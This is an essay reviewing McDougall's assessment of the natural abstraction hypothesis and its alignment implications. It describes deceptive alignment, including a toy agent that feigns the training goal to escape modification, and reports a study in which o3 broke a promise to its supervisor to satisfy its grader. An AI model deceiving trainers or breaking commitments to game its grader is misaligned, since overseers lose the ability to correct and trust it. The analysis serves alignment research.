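# Callum McDougall's Review of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis

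## The hypothesis under review and how it could be tested

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the physical world lends itself to certain summaries, that everyday human concepts are among them, and that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will come to use them. John Wentworth developed the idea in a long series of posts. He works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. If he is right, an AI system that has learned enough about the world will have something close to the human concept of a tree or a person, and engineers could hope to find that concept inside the system and refer to it. Otherwise, the system may use concepts that have no human counterpart.

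On 14 December 2021 Callum McDougall posted *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, subtitled "Implications and Evidence", on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where alignment researchers publish. He wrote it in the Stanford Existential Risks Institute's ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), where the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger mentored him. The post assesses how far the existing evidence supports Wentworth's hypothesis, and what would follow for alignment if the hypothesis held strongly, weakly or not at all. More than a year later, *Natural Abstractions* (Leon Lang et al., 2023) still called it the largest existing distillation of Wentworth's programme.

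### What an abstraction keeps

McDougall starts from a system $X$ with a great many details and some other thing $Y$ that $X$ affects. Between them lies noise, which drowns most of the details of $X$ before they can make any difference to $Y$. An abstraction is a function $f$ that takes the full state of $X$ and returns only the information that gets through. In terms of probabilities, someone who knows $f(X)$ can predict $Y$ as well as someone who knows all of $X$:

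$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

The function depends only on $X$, not on the pair $(X, Y)$. McDougall stresses this because a good abstraction has to work for everything far from $X$. An astronomer who replaces a star with a point mass to calculate one planet's path can use the same point mass for any other distant body.

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a sealed box, which he returns to in *The Plan* (2025), the latest of his yearly accounts of the programme. A litre of helium at room temperature holds roughly $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms, and a full classical description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. Suppose an observer knows all these numbers almost perfectly. Every collision multiplies the error in the velocities, so the error grows exponentially, and the observer soon has no idea where any particular atom is. Collisions cannot change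 the total energy $E$, the number of atoms $N$ or the volume of the box $V$, so $f(X) = (E, N, V)$. From then on, nobody can do better than the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for the spread of speeds in a gas, with those three values put in. The abstraction is natural in the sense that a superintelligence or an alien would be in the same position as a human physicist, because the collisions destroy the information regardless of who is observing.

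McDougall's mechanical example is a gear, which consists of an immense number of jostling atoms but affects the rest of the gearbox through only one number, its angle of rotation. The gear and the gas are both examples favorable to the hypothesis. Physicists can list the quantities that a gas conserves, but nobody has such a list for trees.

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (6 April 2021), Wentworth split the hypothesis into three sub-claims and proposed a kind of experiment for each. McDougall adopted this division.

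- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself holds all the information that matters far away. To test it, simulate something realistic in detail and measure how many dimensions the far-reaching information has.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in daily thought and language. To test it, see whether the summaries from the simulation are recognisable.
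- Convergence: a wide variety of learning systems acquire and use approximately the same summaries. To test it, train a model on a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside the model.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He regards convergence as more mathematical, to be settled by theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments, though he expected to need experiments to find out which theorems to prove. When a reader suggested comparing the predictions and recommendations of different systems, Wentworth answered that this would not establish convergence, because his claim concerns internal structures, and these can be quite different even in two systems whose predictions and recommendations all agree.

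### One definitive set or a limited stock

In a reply to Wentworth's plan, John Maxwell separated two versions of the hypothesis, which differ in how closely an AI's concepts must match ours. McDougall relies on this distinction throughout his review. Under the unique abstraction hypothesis, there is one definitive set of abstractions, on which humans and AI systems converge. Under the useful abstraction hypothesis, there are only a limited number of good abstractions, few enough that an AI that learns a wide range of them will probably learn ours too. Maxwell believed only the useful version. He argued that the unique version implies a single natural theory for every phenomenon, and that the existence of competing schools in the sciences is evidence against this.

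Having a limited number of abstractions helps little if they vary continuously. Lang and his co-authors give the example of a gear. One system might track its rotational velocity and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted mixture of the two. Varying the weights produces a continuous family of slightly different summaries. Wentworth thinks such families do not occur in practice. In his view, a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no natural concept only slightly different from "tree". He points out that people easily learn a new word from a few examples, which would be hard to explain if the possible meanings were very close together. This is a good argument about human concepts. However, Lang and his co-authors noted that, as of 2023, none of Wentworth's mathematical results showed that abstractions are discrete in this way.

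A commenter on McDougall's post thought the unique and useful versions could both be true. On this view, the complete summary of a system contains everything about it that survives noise, and is unique apart from relabelling. Each learner acquires only part of that summary, depending on what it can sense and what it cares about, so actual minds hold a restricted family of partial abstractions. This reconciles the two versions, but uniqueness then doesn't ensure the overlap between learners' concepts that matters for alignment, since two learners could draw on the same complete summary and share hardly any concepts. Lang and his co-authors list the missing step as a separate claim, that a general-purpose learner can pick up any natural abstraction once its surroundings make it relevant, much as people from a snowless country grasp "snow" soon after they see some.

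The same commenter complained that McDougall had ignored how to draw the boundaries around an abstraction, which is a large part of the hypothesis. We have to know which variables belong to $X$ before we can say what matters far from $X$. Wentworth approaches this through Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables around a region such that, once we know the layer's state, the inside gives no further information about the outside. The commenter considered how to draw boundaries the most important question for settling the hypothesis.

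The complaint seems fair, since the difficulty appears even in tiny systems. Lang and his co-authors imagine two particles on a line, with positions that are either both positive or both negative. The two positions share information, because each reveals the sign of the other. That shared information disappears if the variables are instead the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that the structure of the universe makes some choices of variables more natural than others. He argued that because interactions are local, variables that mix distant regions of space are unnatural from the outset. His critics remained doubtful, since a centre of mass seems a reasonable variable.

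### Loose definitions, missing data and Olah's graph

McDougall responds early to the objection that human definitions are always imperfect. Any verbal definition of a chair includes some things that are not chairs and excludes some that are, which might suggest that there is no crisp concept behind the word. He answers that a definition is only a measurable proxy for the concept, and that people are bad at making such proxies. He compares a concept to a Gaussian cluster, a cloud of points that is dense in the middle and thins out in every direction. No box will contain every point of the cloud, but its mean (where the centre lies) and covariance (how far the cloud spreads each way) describe it completely.

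The move is sound, but it can explain away a lot. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height, and lawmakers changed this after the invention of the aeroplane. One commenter on Wentworth's plan thought people had reshaped a concept to suit a new purpose, while Wentworth thought they had corrected a bad definition of an unchanged concept. It is not obvious what fact about the case would show which of them is right.

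McDougall also narrows the hypothesis to minds with similar priors (background knowledge and starting assumptions), because the abstractions a mind forms depend on what it already knows. His example is quantum mechanics, which teachers long presented as wave-particle duality. McDougall considers this a terrible way to think about it. It squashes together two familiar models because people have no everyday experience of the quantum world from which to form a better one.

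*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), which quotes McDougall's definition, describes two systems with identical goals that explore the same world, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. Only the system with the colour camera forms a concept of blue. Few people would count this against the hypothesis, since the cameras explain the difference. But if any difference in data or background knowledge can excuse a failure to converge, it becomes hard to name a failure that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

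McDougall borrows a graph from Chris Olah, a leading researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. It forecasts how understandable models will be as they grow stronger, and is not based on measurements. Simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Understandability then falls in the "valley of confused abstractions", where models are too strong to be simple but lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and so rely on muddled ones. It rises again near human level, as the models' concepts come to resemble ours, and falls beyond that as models move towards concepts that people do not have.

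McDougall uses the shape of this curve to judge how strong a form of the hypothesis is true. Any hump near human level gives the hypothesis some support, because it means models gain power by acquiring humanlike concepts. If a very strong version were true, the later drop would sometimes never come, since human concepts would already be about the best available. He finds that quite unlikely, especially for tasks where humans have poor prior knowledge. The commenter who proposed partial summaries was less troubled by the drop and compared it to the shift from classical to quantum physics. Someone from two centuries ago would find quantum concepts very hard, but could perhaps still learn them.

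McDougall later places several awkward findings about image classifiers in the valley, but one can place almost any model with strange concepts there after the fact. The idea is easier to test as a prediction that the mismatch with human concepts should shrink as models approach human ability.

### The abstraction thermometer

In April 2021, Wentworth set out a plan to test the hypothesis by building what he called an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in an environment and represents them in a standard format. The final test would be to run it on the real world and see whether it returned objects that people recognise. Before that, he planned to compute the abstractions of simulated systems directly, train various models on those systems and check what the models had learned. He would then prove theorems to explain the results and run further experiments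 on cases the theorems did not cover. He set aside six months for the work, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund.

The obstacle was the amount of computation required. To work out exactly what one region reveals about a distant one, a program has to sum over every possible state of the noise in between, and even writing down the answer takes space that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wentworth therefore began with a case where the sums are easy. In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, also from April 2021, he built a random network of 50,000 variables, laid out on a plane so that most pairs are far apart. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it, plus Gaussian noise. The covariance matrix between two regions in such a network captures everything that one reveals about the other, and its rank (the number of non-zero singular values) is the number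 of variables that a complete summary needs.

Two distant regions with 109 and 129 variables gave at most seven non-zero values, and Wentworth thought the true number was closer to three and the rest came from numerical error. When he compared the first region with another distant one, about three variables again sufficed, eight at most, and two of them were almost the same as before, with correlations of around 0.996. When he enlarged a region, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the summary stayed the same size, so the summary was not simply the boundary variables. Random graphs without a spatial layout needed ten or twelve dimensions, and their summaries matched less reliably.

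This is decent evidence for abstractability in one artificial world, but it has no bearing on human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

Wentworth next hoped to handle more realistic systems by treating them as linear over small regions. In September, he reported in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* that this had failed because of chaos. A chaotic system moves far from its starting point and later returns arbitrarily close to it, but a linear approximation covers only the immediate neighbourhood. The information that chaos erases depends on this whole loop, so no local calculation can reveal it. This was a serious setback because the gas example depends on chaos.

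Wentworth's main positive result was the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. It applies to a system inside a series of nested layers, where the system's influence must cross every layer to reach anything distant. The amount of information about the system can only fall or stay level from one layer to the next, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. In the long run, the layers either conserve a piece of information perfectly or lose it completely. Wentworth also found that perfect conservation requires a deterministic constraint, a quantity that is exactly equal in two parts of the system, as the energy of an isolated gas is the same now and an hour from now. Finding such quantities involves solving equations, which is much easier than computing high-dimensional integrals. He ended the update feeling very close to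 his first big milestone, a program that takes in a simulation and returns its natural abstractions. McDougall's post, three months later, describes the plan and refers readers to Wentworth for the results.

### From the 2023 critique to natural latents

By March 2023, almost two years after the announcement, there had been no major empirical tests. Lang and his co-authors found this worrying because Wentworth had developed the theory to make tests possible and had sounded optimistic three times in 2021 about running them soon. They also thought the Telephone Theorem was narrower than his description of it. The theorem concerns the limit of infinite distance. At a great enough distance, such as in another galaxy, a gear's rotation is lost in noise, but a few feet away it is the sort of detail an abstraction should keep. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of dimensions in the summary,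 although Wentworth had called abstractability "basically proven".

In his reply, Wentworth conceded both points about the theory and admitted that he had been a bit overexcited about the proof. He conceded less about experiments. The previous summer he had run some fairly simple checks on small networks trained to read handwritten digits, and he said that he ran experiments to get to the right answers quickly, not to produce a defensible case for others. He added that for the details still open, it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. His approach may be a sensible way to explore, but it gives outsiders little reason to raise their confidence in a hypothesis that he calls mainly empirical.

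The theory has since become firmer. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They call Alice's latent natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: given the latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.
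- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of the gas. Both portions have the same temperature, and given that temperature, the details of one portion provide no information about the details of the other.

If Alice's latent is natural, then any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation fully determines it. This is because all the information $X_1$ and $X_2$ share must pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent consists of information that both of them contain. The converse also holds. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each of these determines hers, which is the redundancy condition. Both results still hold when there are small errors in the conditions.

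This is the closest result so far to a proof of convergence, but its assumptions leave much open. Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$, which raises the question of boundaries again. Many systems have no natural latent, and an exact one exists only where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given some quantity that they share exactly. An objection from 2023 also still applies. Even if one variable determines another, computing the translation may be infeasible, as it is when reversing a good cryptographic function. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that a related result from the summer of 2025 was wrong, and Lorell (2025) gave a new proof using a different measure of error in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*.

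At the end of 2025, *The Plan* described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and Wentworth and Lorell were looking for the next one. They did not yet know how minds represent the information that natural latents single out, what general form high-level laws such as the gas laws take, or how a network learns to encode the structure of its environment during training. Some readers doubted that a general theory was near. One compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, where many separate ideas contribute. The results listed in *The Plan* going into 2026 do not include a working abstraction thermometer.

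## What the hypothesis would change for alignment

McDougall discusses what the hypothesis would mean for alignment before he turns to the evidence for it. His conclusions are not all reassuring, and most also depend on assumptions about training that are not part of the hypothesis.

### Inner alignment

Engineers train a neural network by choosing a base objective, which is whatever the training process rewards, and adjusting the network until it scores well. Because they don't write a goal into the network, one that learns to plan may pursue a different goal. Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's goal match the base objective.

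*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lamp. During training, pressing a button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later, and nothing else does. The base objective is a lit lamp. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they score the same. Their behavior differs only later, for instance when the button breaks.

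McDougall argues that such mismatches are less likely if the base objective $X$ is a natural abstraction. A capable network would then have a compact concept of $X$ anyway, and training could more easily base the network's goal on that concept than on a proxy that stops matching $X$ after deployment.

This argument is reasonable against distorted versions of $X$, but much weaker against a different natural concept that happens to accompany $X$, since "button" is as natural as "lamp". Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point with evolution, which selected people for reproductive fitness and produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. They give two reasons. Early humans could not observe DNA, so a brain that aimed at genetic fitness would have needed a built-in model of it. And a child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers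 its chance of reproducing twenty years later. If $X$ is natural, the first obstacle mostly disappears, because the network can learn $X$ from its data. The second remains, because a proxy saves the work of calculating which actions serve $X$, and it saves more work in more complex environments.

### Whether understanding the goal leads to deception

McDougall thinks the same fact could make deceptive alignment more likely. A deceptively aligned model pursues some other goal but behaves well in training because it understands what training rewards. If $X$ is natural, the model will understand it sooner and better. McDougall calls a good model of the base objective "a sufficient condition for deception".

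The commenter who had proposed partial summaries restated this as a claim about a necessary condition, but drew the opposite conclusion, that there is less room for deception if a natural $X$ makes the model more likely to have $X$ itself as its goal.

The condition is not sufficient. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a model that has internalised the base objective as its own goal from one that merely represents it as a fact about the world. Their toy example shows what else deception requires. An agent lives on a three-by-three grid for five rounds. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training can alter the agent after each of the first two rounds, but not after that. If the agent heads for B at once, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it pretends to share the training goal by going to A twice,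 it keeps its own goal and reaches B in the remaining three rounds.

If the agent wants A, it understands the reward just as well but has no reason to deceive. If it wants B but cares only about the current round, it goes straight to B and training corrects it. If training can't change it, it can go to B all five times. So to be deceptive, an agent must understand the reward, have a different goal that extends beyond the current round, and face a threat of modification.

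A later commenter made the main point more simply by noting that two chess players may use the same concepts, such as material advantage and king safety, and still want opposite results. The commenter also imagined training that rewards a kind of cheating when people miss it and penalises it when they notice. A model trained this way could learn that humans dislike the cheating without coming to dislike it itself.

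The disagreement is easier to judge with the pieces separated. Let $U$ be the event that the model understands the base objective, $D$ that it has a different and lasting goal, and $H$ that it has reason to hide that goal:

$$P(\text{deception}) = P(U)\,P(D \mid U)\,P(H \mid U, D).$$

McDougall's argument concerns the first factor, $P(U)$, and the commenter's concerns the second, $P(D \mid U)$. Hubinger and colleagues find it plausible that enough training in varied environments will force a model to represent the base objective fully. For very capable systems, $P(U)$ may therefore be close to one whether or not the hypothesis holds, and the hypothesis should have most of its effect through $P(D \mid U)$, which favours the commenter. Timing complicates this, because Hubinger and colleagues expect models to pursue proxies first and perhaps become better aligned later. A model that understands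 $X$ early, while its goal is still a proxy, has longer in which to start pretending.

### Why agents would compete for the same things

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as money or energy. McDougall presents Wentworth's argument connecting this idea to abstraction. If noise wipes out everything about $X$ except the summary $f(X)$, then an agent whose goals lie far from $X$ has no use for the other details, so it will try to control only $f(X)$. For example, someone who wants a computer program's output cares whether each transistor is on or off, but not about its exact voltage.

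Wentworth's example is the strategy game StarCraft. A player's position includes the location of every unit and building, but most of this stops mattering over a long enough stretch of play, because the player can move units anywhere on the map and tear down buildings to put them up elsewhere. Doing so uses up resources, and the player's stock of resources limits their later options. Here "far away" means far in the future, and the resource count is an abstraction because it summarises what the present contributes to that future. It is also an instrumental goal because nearly any plan needs resources.

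The argument applies best to agents with long-term aims, because in a battle that ends in ten seconds, the exact positions of the units may decide the outcome. McDougall hopes that by learning which abstractions an agent uses, researchers could predict which features of the world it will try to control. The commenter on partial summaries added that researchers would need to know how much of the full summary the agent has captured and which parts of it bear on the agent's goal.

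Such an agent could still treat people badly. If it values people only as a means, it cares only about whatever summary of them affects its plans, which could be their labour or their ability to interfere. A commenter on Wentworth's original argument noted that, once the agent has power, most reward functions based on sensory input do not distinguish a future in which humans flourish from one in which they perish.

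### Training models to be interpretable

In 2021 it was unclear whether methods for studying individual neurons would work on much larger systems. McDougall considers instead rewarding models during training for forming concepts that people can understand. If the hypothesis is strongly true, a small reward should be enough, since the model would tend to form such concepts anyway. If it is false, the reward pushes the model away from the concepts most useful to it, and the model may score well on the measure of interpretability without becoming interpretable. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking its target once something optimises for it. In the worst case, the concepts most useful for the hardest tasks are also the hardest for people to understand.

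OpenAI has since tried a version of this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights (connection strengths) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, deleted parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

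One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies its type, and a later component copies the type to the end of the text. A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism.

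Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, greater sparsity made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. This is far more than a nudge toward human concepts, though much of the extra computation is needed because sparse networks are hard to train and to run efficiently. When the researchers enlarged a model and kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, both its predictions and its interpretability improved, so the two are not always in conflict.

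The experiment is mildly encouraging for the hypothesis, because recognisable human concepts appeared even though the training rule only required few connections. But these concepts included quotation marks and nested lists, which people invented and which a model trained on their code could hardly avoid learning. Gao and colleagues also call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They checked only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and in harder tasks they found concepts spread over several nodes that also did other work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. There is little sign so far of these models gaming the measure, but they are small, and McDougall's worry was mainly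 about demanding tasks.

### Alignment by default

The most ambitious implication is that ordinary training might solve much of the alignment problem without special effort. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes a two-stage scenario in which this could happen.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict the world from large amounts of unlabelled data. Prediction alone is not enough to pick out human values. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, but nobody could locate them. Real systems cannot track every molecule, so they rely on abstractions, and Wentworth expects human values to have a simple representation among them, perhaps a direction in the network's internal space. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) provides some support. In certain language models, the direction along which the representations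 of texts varied most measured wellbeing reasonably well, about as well as a smaller model trained for the purpose. Labels were needed only to tell which end of the direction meant higher wellbeing.

In the second stage, engineers train a system on data about what people want and give it access to the first model. A reader of Wentworth's post compared this to a stranger pointing at two power outlets in turn while an observer who doesn't speak their language watches. The observer concludes that the stranger means power outlets, and does not consider "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver". Similarly, a few examples could lead the system to the concept of human values that it already has.

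Any such data are only a proxy for human values. They record what a labelling process produced, so a system that models this process exactly will fit them better than one that models human values. Wentworth suggests that bad data might help. If the labels are noisy enough, the system can't detect the difference between the two models' fit, and may settle on the concept of human values it already has. But the data must still be good enough to point towards values in the first place, and he warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both requirements.

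A rough calculation shows what the noise can and cannot do. Suppose the labels have noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Human values predict labels that are off by a typical amount $\delta$, because the labelling process is biased, and unrelated concepts are off by a larger amount $\Delta$. Ruling out a concept takes a number of examples proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of its error. For the plan to work, the number of examples $n$ must therefore satisfy, roughly,

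$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} < n < \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

More noise raises both limits by the same factor, so the ratio between them, $\Delta^2/\delta^2$, stays the same. Engineers can use more data before the system learns the bias, but they also need more data to point it to human values. The ratio is large only if human values fit the labels much better than unrelated concepts do.

Wentworth gave a 70% chance that training for prediction produces a simple representation of human values, though he later said that readers had mistaken what this figure covered. Given such a representation, he put the chance that the second stage works at 10 to 20%. Multiplying gives

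$$0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14,$$

or 7 to 14%, which agrees with his stated total of about 10%. He gave perhaps half that for the long run, because the first aligned system would have to align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to check that it was aligned itself.

McDougall is also sceptical, because a system that can find an abstraction of human values can probably also find one of "what humans say about values", and the second will fit better if the training signal is human feedback. The objection applies even when the data are too noisy to rule out either concept, because the system then has two ready-made concepts to choose from. A reader had made the same argument under Wentworth's post, adding that there would be many such concepts, one for each group of people and its way of talking. Wentworth agreed and said that his estimate of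 10 to 20% basically came from this consideration, so the objection is no reason to lower it further.

The commenter on partial summaries thought that the noisy-data step amounts to solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and that noise would probably not be enough. The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows when training could equally teach it to report what its human judges will believe. The two problems have the same structure because in each, the data fit both the truth and people's opinion of it, and engineers need training to select the truth.

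### A test with OpenAI's o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which concept training selects. It studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The aim was to find out whether the model was following its users and developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. These normally agree, so the model's behaviour does not reveal which it is following.

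The researchers created a conflict by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The documents had to describe both preferences because, in trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it.

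They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

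Tests with harmless coding style choices had similar results. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. On one style choice, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while a copy that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86.

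This looks much like the failure McDougall predicted, with the grader in place of "what humans say about values". It also bears on his argument about inner alignment. Højmark and colleagues chose the grader, the user and the developer partly because they consider all three to be "natural abstractions" that any capable model has strong reason to represent. If they are right, a model can have natural concepts of both the people it should serve and the process that scores it, and more training can still favour the scoring process. The study does not establish deceptive alignment, because its measure cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another goal.

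The result comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues did not try to teach o3 human values from noisy labels, so Wentworth's second stage remains untested. They designed the experiment on the assumption that the three concepts were natural. They take their results as some evidence that the models' concepts matched the ones in the documents, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could change a model's concepts into ones that are hard to describe in such documents.

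## Human values, cultural differences and Wentworth's reply

McDougall's survey of the evidence starts with human values, where the hypothesis would help alignment most but looks least plausible. Values may not be natural abstractions even if trees and gears are.

### Why values look like an accident

Evolution left people with many rules of thumb that happened to help their ancestors reproduce. These rules are unlikely to have a short description, and an AI that got most of them right but missed one might still produce a future that people would hate. McDougall says that, on this argument, we should initially consider it very unlikely that values are a natural abstraction.

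His first answer is that trees are just as accidental. Wentworth made the same comparison in *Alignment By Default*, where he called trees "organic spaghetti code". The concept of a tree is still natural, because it summarises the information about one tree that is relevant to distant trees. The concept of a human is natural for the same reason, and Wentworth expected humans to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns.

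A natural abstraction need not be simple. In April 2021 Wentworth gave the example of tree DNA. If one tree were all that remained of the Earth, most of its genetic sequence would predict nothing about anything far away. But as long as there are many related trees, what their sequences have in common is informative about all of them. This shared sequence is far too long for anyone to hold in mind, but people can still refer to it and study it. Values could similarly take a long description but be easy to point to.

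The comparison has a gap, though, because values don't become natural just by belonging to humans. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* gave the example of "head or thumb but not any other body part", which picks out parts of a natural object but is a concept that neither brains nor image-recognition networks form. Wentworth had said in 2020 that his largest single source of uncertainty was how to treat the properties of natural abstractions. McDougall admits another difference, which is that anyone can look at a branch, while values are hard to infer from behaviour without the inside view that only humans have. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 plan also argued that a concept can be recovered from the world only if it depends mostly on the thing it refers to. That is plausible for "tree", but "justice" probably also depends on our social instincts, which came out of a long and chaotic evolutionary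 history.

McDougall takes his second answer from Katja Grace, who points out that arguments for the fragility of value often rest on the failure of hand-written descriptions. Such descriptions of chairs fail too, since definitions are only proxies. Wentworth's quick check for a natural abstraction is whether people can usually tell what he means from a few examples, without a formal definition. Values do somewhat better on this check, but McDougall limits the point to people from similar backgrounds, because values differ widely between cultures. The check also relies on human judges, who share an inside view of human values, so passing it is weak evidence about what an AI would learn.

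Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, raised a related objection in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), in which Wentworth guessed that most of their disagreement is about natural abstraction. Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects much larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand", because what is easy depends on who is trying. He thinks human values are heavily reflective too. Wentworth agreed that many particular human values are reflective, such as caring about one's own happiness or wanting some control over one's own future.

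A commenter replied that anything that has to predict people must model their internals, so it will probably represent their values more or less explicitly. This seems right for an AI that learns from human behaviour. But such an AI would arrive at the concept of human values differently from how humans do, and the commenter saw no reason to expect its own goals to resemble the values it had modelled.

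### Cultures and navigators

McDougall next considers cultural differences, which are a problem for ordinary concepts as well as for values. He cites the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, that the language people speak influences how they think, and Richard Nisbett's book *The Geography of Thought*. Nisbett suggests that the Western distinction between "human" and "animal" made evolution particularly hard to accept, and that people in the East accepted it more readily because they had never assumed that humans sat at the top of a chain of being. Sorting things into categories also seems to come more naturally in the West. McDougall imagines training one AI on English text and another on Chinese text, and asks which abstractions would be the natural ones if the two AIs formed different ones.

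Tools can have the same effect as language. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Wentworth's 2021 plan, described how traditional Polynesian navigators sail between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators had extreme difficulty understanding what a bird's-eye map represents.

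McDougall thinks this counts against the strong form of the hypothesis because any two human minds are much more alike than a human mind and an AI. If a wide variety of minds converged on one set of concepts, human minds should have done so easily.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the navigators differed in their tools and training but hardly at all in their brains. An AI trained on English text has nothing like a brain, but it shares much of an English speaker's data. John Maxwell noted in 2021 that a system that learns to predict picture captions has to understand the pictures in English-language terms. The cultural evidence shows that concepts depend on experience and purpose, but it doesn't show that the concepts of an AI trained on human writing will differ more from those of the people who wrote it than two cultures' concepts differ from each other.

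McDougall suggests that a defender of the strong form could say that some cultures' concepts are not natural and arose through accidents of history. For example, "human" may be natural, while the sharp line between humans and animals was a mistake people made before they knew about evolution. This reply saves the hypothesis but makes it less useful because, as Maxwell observed, the people operating an AI would then have to be using the natural concepts themselves. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and a superintelligence might regard us as missing something just as basic.

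The other reply is to give up the unique abstraction hypothesis but keep the useful abstraction hypothesis. The environment may have determined a fixed set of abstractions, from which navigators chose according to their tools, aims and beliefs.

### Is there a fixed stock to choose from?

Wentworth had given Sotala much the same answer in April 2021. Sotala thought that concepts serve tasks. A child finds "adult" a natural concept because adults can help or hinder it in ways that other children can't. Wentworth accepted that values affect which concepts a mind uses. An alien that watches the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface will probably have no concept of a tree, just like an alien that has never seen the Earth. But he thought the available concepts form an approximately discrete set that doesn't depend on values. If so, researchers could specify human concepts precisely without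 first having a detailed model of human values.

A commenter doubted that concepts are discrete and compared them to image compression. If a program has to transmit a picture of a dog using only 100 colours, with as little error as possible, no particular palette is special, and small changes to the task should shift the best choice slightly. The commenter argued that concepts should likewise vary continuously with a mind's values, algorithms, training and senses.

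Wentworth answered with the example of points scattered in six clumps, in two rows of three. Different algorithms will give slightly different centres for each clump and slightly different probabilities that a point belongs to it. But they will find six clusters, or two (top and bottom), or three (left, middle and right), or perhaps one if the algorithm is poor. Their answers won't form a continuous range between one cluster and six.

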